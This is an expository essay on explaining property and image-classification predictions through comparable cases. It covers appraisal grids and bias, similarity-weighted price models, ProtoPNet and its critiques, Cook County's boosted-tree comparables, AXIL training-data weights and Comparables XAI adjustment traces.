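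To reach a higher price, the appraiser would have to change something else. Recording sale A as 2,400 square feet instead of 2,500 would raise its adjusted price to $419,000. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* found signs that some appraisers do this, by looking for houses that the same appraiser had described differently in different reports. When the subject's contract price was above an automated estimate, some appraisers seemed to understate a comparable's features so that it needed a larger upward adjustment. Borrowers with large loans relative to the value of their homes were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on payments if their appraisals contained such inconsistencies.

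So a grid with correct sums can still misrepresent how the appraiser reached the figure. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A buyer who only wants to know whether the house is worth $405,000 can check whether the grid supports that value, regardless of what the appraiser was thinking. A lender deciding whether to hire the appraiser again also needs to know how the appraiser arrived at it.

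Defenders of the grid can fairly say that its visibility helped researchers catch the bias, because it gave them evidence of where in the process the bias came in. Eriksen and colleagues could recalculate each value with equal weights, and the misreporting study could compare descriptions of the same house, only because appraisers had to write these details down. But people had suspected a bias long before that, from the final values alone. In 1996 Man Cho and Isaac Megbolugbe reported that 65% of appraisals in 1993 were above the purchase price and another 30% exactly equal to it. They would have noticed the same pattern even if appraisers had not shown how they reached their values.

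That evidence also took thousands or millions of reports. An owner with a single grid can see that sale A counts for two thirds and ask why, but the appraiser needs only one plausible reason. Only someone who sees many grids can notice that such reasons tend to appear when the average is too low. Angrick and colleagues claim that comparisons have the advantage of letting a user check a single prediction for bias, but that check is better at finding a bad sale or a bad rate than a motive.

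Eriksen and colleagues suggest that appraisers could document and justify their weights, or that lenders could stop telling them the contract price, so that appraisers would have no target to aim for. They also think regulators should let appraisers report a range instead of a single figure. For the owner's house, the adjusted prices range from $395,000 to $410,000, and the appraiser could report that range without choosing weights.

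## Models that decide by comparing cases

A computer program can also value the owner's house from comparable sales. Some programs set the price by other means and look up comparable sales afterwards. Others calculate the price from the comparable sales, so the sales the owner sees are the ones that produced the price.

The simplest method of this kind is nearest neighbours, which gave $385,000 by averaging the appraiser's three sales. Sale A, at $365,000, has the same grade as the owner's house but is 500 square feet smaller. Sales B and C, at $445,000 and $345,000, have the same area as the owner's house but are one grade better and one grade worse. Suppose a program uses only the nearest sale and measures distance by adding the differences in area and grade. If the file records area in thousands of square feet, A is 0.5 away from the owner's house and the other two are 1 away, so the estimate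 is $365,000. If the file records area in square feet, A is 500 away and the other two are still 1 away, so the estimate is $445,000 or $345,000, depending on how the program breaks the tie between B and C.

In 1994, Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described a fuller procedure, case-based reasoning, as a cycle of four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the result after testing it, and retain the new case for later. Reusing a solution can include changing it where the two cases differ. The appraiser does this by adding $45,000 to the price of sale A, whereas nearest neighbours reuses the old prices unchanged.

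Bayesian Patchworks, a method Ramin Moghaddass and Cynthia Rudin designed for medical diagnosis, treats each new patient as a mixture of key past patients. They liken it to the use of comparables in real estate appraisal.

### Learning which houses are alike

Instead of fixing a measure of likeness in advance, a program can learn one from data. Angrick and colleagues predict a price as a weighted average of other houses' prices, where each weight is proportional to

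similarityᵢ = [Σₖ wₖ × |xₖ − xᵢₖ|^q]^(−1/q)

Here xₖ and xᵢₖ are the values of feature k for the subject and house i. The weight wₖ sets how much a difference in that feature counts, and q sets how the differences combine.

With q = 1 and both features counting equally, sale A has a similarity of 1/0.5 = 2 to the owner's house, and sales B and C have 1 each. The estimate is (2 × 365 + 445 + 345)/4 = 380, or $380,000. If area counts four times as much, A's similarity falls to 0.5 and the estimate rises to $389,000. The weight of 4 controls how quickly a sale loses influence as its area differs from that of the owner's house. The owner cannot learn from it what buyers pay for space, as they could from the appraiser's $90 a square foot.

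Angrick and colleagues searched for good settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a group of candidates, combines them and favours the ones that predict best. The algorithm also learned limits on which homes could count as comparable. For example, one of the best settings excluded any home built more than about ten years before or after the one being valued. They used 723,115 Japanese listings, which gave asking prices rather than sale prices, and tested the programs on listings posted from March 2017 onwards.

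| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average of nearby listings, weighted by distance | 16.0% |
| Average of similar listings, with all features counting equally | 13.7% |
| Learned similarity, using at most ten listings | 12.1% |
| Best of three neural networks | 14.3% |

Including the first method's estimate in the networks' inputs helped them. Without it, the best network's error was 19.2%. The researchers did not test methods built from decision trees, which are often hard to beat on this kind of data.

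The comparison methods were also sensitive to unrealistic listings. When the researchers restored 565 listings they had removed for unrealistic prices or locations, every comparison method's error rose by at least 24 percentage points, while the best network's rose by 0.8. A single unrealistic price can distort the average for every house near it. Sparse data also led to large errors. In Nagano prefecture, which had only 165 listings, the learned similarity was wrong by 56% on average and the network by 37%.

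The learned settings can also be misread. Living area had a weight of 0.877 in one successful run and 0.069 in another, although the two versions of the method were equally accurate on average. The runs had different values of q and different limits, so the two weights aren't directly comparable. But someone who saw only the second weight might wrongly conclude that living area hardly matters to house prices in Japan.

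Rodriguez-Serrano's *Prototype-based learning for real estate valuation* (2024) replaces the thousands of stored sales with a short list of prototypes, each with typical features and a price. The program learns both by reducing its prediction error. It prices a house by averaging the prototypes' prices, giving more weight to prototypes that are more like the house. According to *Prototype based models for real estate valuation*, a reader's extracts from the article, 50 prototypes were enough to summarise 21,613 properties around Seattle. The typical error was $62 a square foot, compared with $91 when a standard clustering method chose the 50 prototypes and $115 for nearest neighbours using 50 random houses. Fifty random houses are a weak baseline, but the article also reports accuracy better than or on a par with other machine-learning methods.

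The owner might find a list of 50 typical houses easier to study than a database of sales. However, a prototype may not match any real house. If it doesn't, the owner cannot drive past it or object that its sale was between relatives.

In *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal*, Popelier, Sarazin and colleagues (2026) keep the real sales and train a small neural network to choose among them. The network turns each house into a vector, a list of numbers, and the program scores how well the vectors of two houses match. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The basic version outputs the weighted average of the sale prices, and the extended version adds a second network that raises or lowers this average by a percentage. The table shows the median error in five places, as a share of the estimate or the true price, whichever is smaller. XGBoost is the black-box method from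 earlier.

| Place | Nearest neighbours | XGBoost | Basic version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ille-et-Vilaine, France | 19.2% | 16.1% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| King County, US | 16.8% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| Fayette County, US | 9.6% | 7.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Porto Alegre, Brazil | 11.2% | 12.4% | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| São Paulo, Brazil | 19.7% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 10.1% |

Even the basic version, which only averages, beat XGBoost in all five places. When only a few comparables were allowed, the learned choice also did better than taking the closest sales on the map in four of the five. Only the French data had sale dates, so in the other four places a program could have used a sale that happened after the one it was predicting, which an appraiser can't do.

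These results support Rudin's view that a model can show some of its reasoning without losing accuracy. The owner could see which sales the program used and how much each one counted. But the reason it chose them would lie in the network's vectors, whose numbers have no agreed meaning.

### Identifying a bird from its parts

The bird classifier that Rudin uses as a main example is called ProtoPNet. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced it, and Rudin is one of the authors. The network identifies the species of a bird in four steps:

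1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of at least 128 numbers that represents a patch of the picture.
2. ProtoPNet compares all 49 vectors with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. Each prototype is the vector of a patch from a training photograph, such as the head of a woodpecker.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the score of the patch that matches best.
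4. It multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The score in step 3 is

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where d is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, identical vectors score 9.2, vectors 0.1 apart score 4.6 and vectors 1 apart score 0.7.

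In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the best match for a stored head of that species scored 6.499, and the best match for a stored wing scored 4.392. If both weights are 1, the two matches would add 10.891 points to the total for that species. A reader who thinks the wing match is a mistake can subtract 4.392 and check whether another species would have the highest total.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the image network so that every photograph has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species, while its patches stay far from other species' prototypes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real photograph of the species, so that people can see where it came from. The third adjusts the weights, pushing towards zero most of those that connect a species to other species' prototypes. Without this stage, many explanations would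 take the form "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a gull".

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six image networks and compared each version with the ordinary network, using photographs cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. Two versions beat the ordinary network, by up to 2.9 percentage points, and four did worse, by up to 3.5. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes a reader would have to check.

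Later versions have closed the gap. *Diverse by Design* (2026) reports 81.7% accuracy on the same collection of birds, compared with 80.1% for the original ProtoPNet using the same image network. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on five collections (birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers), its model consistently beat the ordinary networks it was built on.

OPAL achieves this partly by giving up the stored examples. Its prototypes are fixed directions in the space of vectors, with a few reserved for each class, and the network is trained to match parts of a picture to them. At each place in the picture, the prototypes' activations must add up to a fixed total, which encourages each prototype to specialise in a different part. The user can see exactly which patch supplied each score. But no prototype corresponds to a particular training photograph, so the explanation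 is more about which parts of the picture counted than about which examples they resemble.

### Alike to the network, alike to a person

The final sum in ProtoPNet is as easy to follow as the appraiser's, but the similarity scores that go into it are opaque because the vectors come from an image network that nobody can follow. A score of 6.499 for two heads does not show whether they matched in colour, shape or texture. If asked why two houses were similar, an appraiser would probably mention their size or their kitchens.

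To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet stretches the 7 × 7 grid of scores over the photograph as a heat map, much as Grad-CAM does, and draws a box around the hottest 5%. Like a saliency map, this picture doesn't show what matched there. The box can also be in the wrong place, since the vector in one cell can depend on pixels far outside that cell. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, describes a test that alters the background and measures how much the prototype scores change. The test can reveal that the model relies on a region outside the box.

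In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the image parts that ProtoPNet rates as similar also look similar to people. In their first experiment, they made changes to photographs that were too small for people to notice, trying to move a prototype's best match to a part of the image that clearly didn't resemble it. In one case, a stored prototype of a bird's head matched another bird's stomach better than that bird's head. They tested 200 correctly identified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. At least one match moved in 99.5% of the photographs for one version of ProtoPNet and in 93% for another.

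Someone had to design those changes, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. The second experiment used a more realistic problem. The researchers heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. People can barely see the difference. The three networks they trained identified 80% to 82% of new birds when the test photographs of those species were compressed too, but only 45% to 50% when none were.

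The networks had evidently learned to use the traces of compression as a clue to the species, but the explanations showed parts of birds next to similar parts of other birds. When the researchers removed the compression from a photograph, the similarity scores dropped sharply even though the bird looked the same. A user who saw only the original explanation would have had no reason to suspect that compression mattered.

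The stored picture may also affect the decision less than it seems to. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) altered a newer prototype network so that its explanations compared birds with parts of cars, and it still identified birds with 85% accuracy. A person would reject such an explanation but might accept an equally meaningless match between two birds.

I don't think these experiments show that ProtoPNet's explanations are false. The scores it reports are the ones the network added up, unlike an imitation model's. The error comes when a person compares two birds' heads and assumes that a feature such as the red crown explains the score, when the network may have used something else.

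### Whether people can use the comparisons

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can judge predictions from explanations. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited online, and compared ProtoPNet with Grad-CAM and two other methods. The people in the bird studies saw no species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73% of the correct predictions and 54% of the incorrect ones. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 72% and 67%. ProtoPNet's explanations made people somewhat more likely to doubt an incorrect prediction, but people still believed more than half of the incorrect ones.

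In the other task, people saw explanations for four possible species and were asked which was correct. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. When the network's answer was right, people chose it 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM. A saliency map, which only marks part of the image, was more useful here than a model designed to be interpretable. With ProtoTree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a prototype is present, people were right only 33.8% of the time.

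The comparison is not entirely fair to ProtoPNet. A full explanation for one species has ten prototypes with their source pictures, heat maps, scores and weights. After trial runs, the researchers showed mainly the matches and left out most of the technical details, so participants could not check the sum, which is the most transparent part. The participants also weren't bird experts. Still, an explanation that is too complicated to show people in full has a real limitation.

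Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched parts looked. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. The results suggest that people and these models disagree about similarity in ordinary pictures as well as in the altered ones Hoffmann and colleagues used.

### Attempts to repair the comparison

Training the networks on altered pictures can make them less sensitive. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training against tiny changes cut the success rate of their first experiment from 99.5% to 34% for one network, but also reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing random training photographs of every species worked better against the second problem. The networks then identified 76% to 78% of birds in uncompressed photographs, and their similarity scores varied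 less, though they were still not completely stable.

Other repairs are meant to show the user what matched. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) represent each prototype with several patches instead of one and report comparable accuracy. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but show different parts of different birds, the user can guess that the prototype represents the colour. Elhadri and colleagues point out that people must still work out the common feature, much as they must name the concepts that CRAFT finds.

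LucidPPN, which the survey also covers, separates colour from shape and texture, so an explanation can at least show how much colour contributed. Another approach is to change only the colour of a patch and see whether the prototype still responds, much like running the house program again with a different floor area. This seems to me the most promising test, because it gives direct evidence of what the score depends on and requires no new model.

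People can also edit the prototypes. With ProtoPDebug, users mark prototypes that rely on something irrelevant, such as the background, and further training discourages the network from learning them again. An ordinary saliency map gives users no list of prototypes to edit. But users can only remove a bad prototype if they recognise it as bad, and the prototypes that relied on traces of compression looked like ordinary images of birds.

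Elhadri and colleagues conclude that people are still less likely to use these models than black boxes, partly because the models predict less accurately. OPAL's results suggest that accuracy is becoming less of an obstacle. The survey's other criticisms still apply, including that the same model can learn different prototypes in each training run and that researchers have not agreed on how to judge the explanations.

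### Comparing without adjusting

The house-price programs choose and weigh comparable sales as an appraiser does, often with weights that are easier to check. Most leave out the adjustment, which changes what an owner can do with the explanation. The table applies three of the earlier objections to the appraiser's grid and to the simple similarity formula that gave $380,000. Values are in thousands of dollars.

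| Objection | Appraiser's grid | Similarity-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 380 |
| Sale A was between relatives and should not count | 395 | 395 |
| Buyers here pay $100 a square foot | 402 | No rate to change |
| Sale B is really grade 5 | 417 | 445 |

The average starts $20,000 lower because sale A is a smaller house and the calculation doesn't adjust for size. The owner can remove a sale from either calculation, but cannot dispute a price per square foot in the average because it doesn't use one. If sale B turns out to have the same area and grade as the owner's house, its distance becomes zero, the formula gives it unlimited weight, and the other two sales no longer affect the result. An appraiser would usually be reluctant to rely entirely on one sale.

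An average also cannot fall outside the range of the prices it combines. With these three sales, the average for the 4,000-square-foot, grade 8 mansion cannot exceed $445,000, whatever the weights, whereas the grid gives $640,000. This limit is tolerable if the database contains other mansions, but it makes the programs weakest for unusual houses, whose owners may most want an explanation.

Some programs, such as Rodriguez-Serrano's, make a crude adjustment for size by averaging prices per square foot. Sale A sold for $146 a square foot, so this method would value a 3,000-square-foot version of it at $438,000. That adds $73,000 for the extra 500 square feet, while the appraiser adds $45,000. The method adds more because the average price per square foot includes the value of the land and the kitchen, which were already counted in the price of the original 2,500 square feet.

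The extended program from Popelier and colleagues works more like an appraiser, since it learns an adjustment from data. Suppose it found a weighted average of $380,000 and raised it by about 5% to reach $400,000. The owner would know the size of the adjustment but not how much of it was for area and how much for grade, because a network produces a single percentage for all the sales together, whereas the grid lists each difference on its own line. The extended version was more accurate than the basic one in all five places, but it also weights the sales differently, so the adjustment may not account for the whole gain.

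Image models have the same gap. *INSightR-Net* (2022), which predicts a number from a picture, takes a weighted average of the numbers attached to its prototypes. It has no step for adjusting a prototype's number when the new picture shows a more severe case. ProtoPNet chooses among species, so it has no number to adjust, but it also cannot count how often a part appears or take account of how the parts fit together. If a bird has the right head but a tail that is too long for it, a birdwatcher might say so, but ProtoPNet can only give the tail a lower score.

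These house-price models avoid one of the appraiser's faults, choosing weights to match the contract price, because none of them takes that price as an input.

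## Comparable sales supplied after a model has set the price

An owner may ask for comparable sales even when the valuation came from a model that doesn't compare houses. Software can find similar sales afterwards, and the results may look like an appraiser's grid. But the model set the value before the software selected the sales, so the owner needs to know how the sales relate to that value.

The Cook County Assessor's Office, which values homes in and around Chicago for property tax, trains a model of this kind on past sales. The finished model prices a house without looking up any of those sales, so *How Residential Property Is Valued* is only indirectly correct when it tells owners that the office estimates a home's value from recent sales of similar homes in and around the neighbourhood. Owners still ask, "What comparable sales did you use to value my property?"

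A list of influential inputs seemed inadequate as an answer. In *Measuring Impact* (2024), Nicole Jardine, the office's chief data officer, calls SHAP values confusing because readers have to understand the baseline. An owner who doesn't know the baseline can learn little from one of Jardine's examples, in which a floor area of 1,197 square feet gets a score of −$49,459.

### Two trees and four sales

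The office's model consists of boosted decision trees. A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the living area is at most 1,224.5 square feet, to sort houses into groups called leaves. It assigns the same amount to every house in a leaf. A boosted model adds up the amounts from many trees, each of which corrects part of the error that the earlier trees left.

Suppose a model learns from four sales, at 300, 320, 400 and 420 thousand dollars. It starts from their average, 360. The first tree puts sales 1 and 2 in one leaf and sales 3 and 4 in the other. On average, the first pair sold for 50 less than 360 and the second pair for 50 more. With a learning rate of 0.5, the model moves its estimates by half of these differences, to 335 and 385.

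The second tree puts sales 1, 2 and 3 together and sale 4 by itself. The first three prices are now 35 below, 15 below and 15 above their estimates. On average they are 11.7 below, so the model lowers all three estimates by half of that. The price of sale 4 is still 35 above its estimate, so the model raises that estimate by half of 35.

| Sale | Price | Starting estimate | After the first tree | After the second tree |
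|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 360 | 335 | 329.2 |
| 2 | 320 | 360 | 335 | 329.2 |
| 3 | 400 | 360 | 385 | 379.2 |
| 4 | 420 | 360 | 385 | 402.5 |

A new house that falls into the same leaves as sale 3 would also get 379.2. Two trees are easy to follow, but real models often have hundreds. The Cook County Assessor's Office (2023) says in its model documentation that boosted trees consistently beat the other methods it tried, but that they are relatively hard to explain.

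### Counting the leaves that two houses share

The office's method finds comparables using the leaves. With a single tree, the comparables for a house are the past sales in the same leaf. But a single tree is too crude. In the office's worked example of houses in Ames, Iowa, the first tree puts a target house from 1997 in the same leaf as one from 1959. The office says an appraiser would probably laugh at such comparables.

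Adding trees separates such houses, but soon no sale shares every leaf with the target. The office therefore scores each sale by the share of trees in which it lands in the target's leaf. The target has 1,629 square feet of living area and sold for $189,900. These are some of the scores with ten trees:

| Sale | Living area, square feet | Year built | Sale price | Leaves shared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
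| 3 | 1,604 | 1998 | $195,500 | 6 of 10 |
| 62 | 1,661 | 1998 | $224,900 | 6 of 10 |
| 84 | 1,571 | 1993 | $178,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 60 | 1,978 | 2003 | $318,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 55 | 1,694 | 2008 | $245,350 | 1 of 10 |

Sale 55 is close to the target in size but 11 years newer. The office explains that year built predicts price well, so many of the trees' splits use it, and houses of different ages tend to end up in different leaves. The score therefore gives more weight to the features the model uses most to predict price, and nobody has to choose the weights. Unlike nearest neighbours, the score also doesn't depend on units, because a split at 1,224.5 square feet divides the houses the same way if the file records area in thousands of square feet.

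The counts look too low. Houses in the same leaf of a tree must get the same amount from that tree, and the office also lists these amounts. Sale 3 gets the same amount as the target from nine trees, though its count is six, and sale 55 does so from four, though its count is one. Different leaves could give equal amounts by chance, but probably not this often. With the higher counts, sale 3 would still come first and sale 55 joint last, so this seems to be a slip in the example and not a flaw in the method.

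A more serious problem is that every tree counts equally toward similarity. A sale that falls in a different leaf from the target loses as much similarity in the tenth tree, which adds $605 to the target's price, as in the first, which adds $184,306. The first tree's amount is 93% of the ten-tree total of about $199,000. Most of it reflects the general level of house prices, since another house in the example gets $195,367 from a different leaf of the same tree. But even the difference between those two leaves, about $11,000, is more than three times the most that any later tree adds to the target's price.

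The scores also don't show how to get from the sales to the estimate. Sales 3 and 62 have an average price of $210,200, about $11,000 more than the ten trees' estimate for the target. In an appraiser's grid, a difference like that would be explained by the adjustments and weights, which the owner doesn't have here.

### What Cook County owners see now

Since September 2025, owners have been able to look up the office's *Home Value Report*, which shows the "top five most significant sales" for a home and the data the model used, and scores the home's features by how much they mattered. The office announced the report in *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025), explaining that it had already published the model's code, but that understanding the code required knowledge of programming and machine learning.

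The Cook County Assessor's Office still describes the reports as experimental in the documentation for *HomeVal* (2024), the software that produces them. According to the model's documentation, the list of sales follows the leaf-sharing method only loosely, and the software makes the list after training the model. The office has since added code for several ways of weighting the trees. One counts them equally, and another gives more weight to trees that reduced the model's error more. In February 2026, the office's developers were discussing a change that would keep all the candidate methods in the code. Today's reports may therefore not use equal counting to pick their five sales.

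The office also warns that its analysts review the model's estimates neighbourhood by neighbourhood and may change them, so the official value may differ from the one explained in the report. It adds that it does not use the report to find comparables when it reviews appeals, so an owner could show that all five sales were poor matches and still have to argue the appeal using other sales.

Jardine reports an internal check of 113,000 of the comparables. They had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's estimates they were supposed to explain, and half were within 1,501 feet of the home being valued. This is good evidence that the sales are relevant, but weaker evidence that they influenced the estimates, because a method that just looked for nearby houses with similar estimates might do equally well.

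### Giving the important trees more weight

*What Makes a Peer?* (Frank, Saha and colleagues, 2026) weights each tree by how much it reduced the model's error during training. In the four-sale example, the first tree cuts the square root of the average squared error from 51.0 to 26.9, and the second cuts it to 20.5. Their shares of the total reduction, 0.79 and 0.21, are their weights. Sale 4 shares a leaf with sale 3 only in the first tree, so their similarity is 0.79. It shares a leaf with sales 1 and 2 only in the second, so its similarity to each is 0.21. If the trees counted equally, all three similarities would be 0.5.

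The researchers work at BlackRock, an investment company, and developed the method to find comparable private companies, which are rarely sold and often disclose little. They trained boosted trees on about 53,000 companies with known valuations. They then valued companies from their nearest neighbours rather than using the trees' own estimates. For financial-services companies, the trees' similarity scores gave lower errors than standard distance measures or similarity between written descriptions, however many neighbours the researchers used.

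The quality of these neighbours depends on the model that defines them. The trees accounted for 46% of the variation in log valuations, and revenue was missing for 78% of companies. Two companies can share many leaves because they are alike or because the model had no information to separate them.

The BlackRock test computed the new estimate from the neighbours' valuations, as models that compare cases do. Cook County's model does not compute its estimate from the five sales, and better weights for the trees would not change that.

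### Rewriting the price as a sum of past prices

For some boosted models, Geertsema and Lu (2023) show in *AXIL* how to rewrite each estimate exactly as a weighted sum of the prices in the training data. This works because the model calculates its estimates by averaging, subtracting, adding and multiplying by a fixed learning rate. If the groups of houses stay the same, these steps only scale past prices and combine them.

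In the four-sale example, the starting estimate is the plain average, so each sale has a weight of 0.25. Each tree then updates the weights for a house:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × (equal shares for the sales in the house's leaf − the leaf's average old weights)

The weights for the third house change like this:

| | Sale 1 | Sale 2 | Sale 3 | Sale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
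| After the first tree | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| After the second tree | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.4375 | 0.271 |

Sale 4 loses weight at the last step because it isn't in the third house's leaf. The three houses that are in the leaf had old weights of 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375 on sale 4, which average 0.208. Half of that is 0.104, and 0.375 − 0.104 = 0.271. As exact fractions, the final weights are 7/48, 7/48, 21/48 and 13/48, so the estimate is

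(7 × 300 + 7 × 320 + 21 × 400 + 13 × 420) / 48 = 379.2

This is the price the two trees gave. Sale 4 counts almost twice as much as sale 1 or sale 2, although counting leaves equally made all three look equally similar to the third house. The error-based weights ranked them correctly but exaggerated the difference, at 0.79 against 0.21.

A sale can affect a house's estimate without sharing any leaf with the house. Sale 1 shares none with the fourth house, yet it has a weight of 0.0625 in that house's estimate, partly because it contributed to the starting average. Weights can also be negative, so that a higher price for a past sale lowers the estimate, which an appraiser would have trouble explaining to a client. Suppose the second tree had paired sale 1 with sale 3 instead. If sale 4 had sold for more, the first tree would have raised the estimate for sale 3, because it paired those two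 sales. The second tree would then have made a smaller upward correction in the leaf that sales 1 and 3 share, which would pull sale 1's estimate down. At a learning rate of 0.5, this effect exactly cancels the positive weight that sale 4 has from the earlier steps. At 0.6, sale 4's weight in the first house's estimate would be −0.05.

The method is fast enough for large collections of sales. A table of every weight for a million cases would take 8 terabytes, but Geertsema and Lu work backwards through the trees to calculate only the weights for the requested estimates. With 10 million training cases and 100 trees, ten estimates took about two minutes on a single computer.

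### Testing the weights

Geertsema and Lu tested AXIL on 20 data sets of between 252 and 10,000 cases, using models with 100 trees. They first changed the recorded outcomes of some training cases, kept the trees' groups fixed, and measured how the predictions changed. AXIL's weights give this effect exactly, by construction. The effects implied by two other methods, TREX and BoostIn, had average correlations of 0.67 and 0.28 with the true effects. Neither method is meant to measure this effect, but the low correlations mean that their scores can't be treated as shares of a prediction.

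The researchers also removed the cases that each method ranked as most influential for a prediction, up to 2% of the data, then retrained the model from scratch and measured how much the prediction changed. Retraining can produce different groups, so AXIL's guarantee no longer applies and it could fail this test. It still had the highest average score on 14 data sets and was statistically tied for the best on four more. It was significantly ahead of every rival on only five, so its lead was often small. On the Boston housing data, removing AXIL's top cases changed predictions by 1.81 on average, compared with 1.59 for the best rival and 0.67 for random cases.

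The rewriting is exact for boosted models trained to minimise squared error, and for single trees and random forests. It fails for models trained to minimise absolute error and for those that use L1 regularisation, a setting that shrinks each leaf's correction and sets small ones to zero. With this setting, a slightly higher past price might have no effect until the correction became large enough not to be set to zero. The Cook County office lists L1 regularisation among the settings it tunes, so AXIL's weights would not be exact for its model unless the tuning turned it off.

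Most boosted models that answer yes-or-no questions are also excluded, because they start from the logarithm of the odds instead of an average. A lender that used one could not give a refused applicant an exact list of the past borrowers behind the decision. Geertsema and Lu prove that no fixed set of weights on the training examples exists for ordinary neural networks either. Their approach gives an approximation for small changes in the training data, but they leave assessing its quality to later work.

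### Influential sales and influential inputs

AXIL scores past cases, whereas the attributions in earlier sections score the inputs of the current case. An owner can investigate a past sale more easily than a score for floor area, because the sale has an address and a price. The weights also allow exact calculations, which a list of the five most significant sales does not. If sale 4 actually sold for $430,000 instead of $420,000, the third house's estimate should be higher by 13/48 of $10,000, or about $2,700, as long as the groups stay the same.

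In one sense, the weights explain how the model used the past prices, but they leave out how it used the facts about the owner's house. AXIL uses only which houses shared a leaf in each tree, not the splits that put them there. Suppose sales 1 and 2 are small houses of low grade, and sales 3 and 4 are large houses of high grade. The first tree could have split on area or on grade and produced the same groups, so all the weights and estimates for these four houses would be identical. But a small house of high grade that joins sales 1, 2 and 3 in the second tree would be priced at $329,200 if the first tree split on area, and at $379,200 if it split on grade. This is the same ambiguity as in the multiplying and adding programs, with sales in place of inputs.

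The weights also don't show what would happen if the owner corrected the file. Suppose the owner's house falls into the same leaves as sale 3, but its recorded area is wrong, and the correct area would move it into sale 4's leaf in the second tree. The correction would raise the estimate from $379,200 to $402,500 and sale 4's weight from 27% to 69%. The owner couldn't have learned from the original list that the house was near a cutoff, or that the cutoff concerned area.

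Another common objection is that a sale should not count, perhaps because it was between relatives, but the price without that sale is ambiguous. If the owner crosses out sale 4 and scales up the other three weights, the result is $364,000. Training the model without sale 4 but keeping the same groups would have given $370,000, and new training might also change the groups. Crossing out a sale in an appraiser's grid is simpler because the rates and the other adjusted prices can stay as they are.

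The sum is exact only if it includes every sale, and Cook County's model is trained on hundreds of thousands of them. A report that listed only the five sales with the largest weights would also have to give their combined share of the estimate. If that share were 10%, the owner could prove that all five sales were irrelevant and still not know whether the estimate was wrong.

An exact list of influential sales improves on a list of sales that merely resemble the house, because it replaces a vague claim about similarity with numbers that someone can check. But an owner who asks why sale 4 has a weight of 0.271 can learn only that the trees grouped the houses in a certain way. Finding out why they were grouped that way requires examining the trees themselves.

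### Tracing the price from one house to another

Unlike both of these lists, Comparables XAI, the method from Zhang and colleagues, includes an adjustment for each difference between the comparable and the subject. It starts from the comparable's actual sale price and changes the comparable's features to match the subject's, usually one at a time. At each step, it uses the AI model to estimate how much the change is worth.

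In the multiplying house program, starting from the neighbour's house at $260,000, increasing the area to 3,000 square feet raises the price to $340,000, and then increasing the grade to 5 raises it to $400,000. The adjustments are $80,000 for area and $60,000 for grade. A trace follows only one order of change, whereas the Shapley values average over both, but it also shows the owner that the program would price a 3,000-square-foot house of grade 4 at $340,000. The adding program would price that house at $350,000, so the trace distinguishes two programs that had identical Shapley values. It still doesn't reveal the whole formula or the price of the mansion.

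The method can also use the appraiser's three sales, with the program's adjustments instead of the appraiser's rates. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Sale | Sale price | Program's estimate for the sale | Program's adjustment | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 365 | 350 | +50 | 415 |
| B | 445 | 460 | −60 | 385 |
| C | 345 | 340 | +60 | 405 |

The adjusted prices average about 402, while the program's estimate for the owner's house is 400. They differ because the program's errors on each of the three sales carry over into the adjusted prices. If its estimates had been 15 too low on all three, the average would have been 415, and the explanation given to the owner would have supported a higher price than the one it was meant to explain.

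With a real model, the software has to find a good route from one house to the other. Zhang and colleagues fit a chain of straight-line segments to the model's estimates, and train it to minimise

mismatch with the model + 10 × size of the changes + 10 × repeated changes + reversals + unevenness

The last four terms make the trace easier to read. They favour steps that change few features, change each feature only once, keep moving in the same direction and have similar effects on the price. Pushing harder for readability made the traces less faithful, so these settings are a compromise.

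In one example from the interface, the subject property has 910 square feet of living area, and a comparable with 1,180 square feet sold for $600,000. The trace subtracts $76,800 from that price for the subject's smaller area, adds $2,800 for its better condition, and adds $44,800 because it is nearer to downtown, though only by 0.05 miles (about 260 feet). Few appraisers would accept that last adjustment, and an owner could challenge it without knowing anything about AI.

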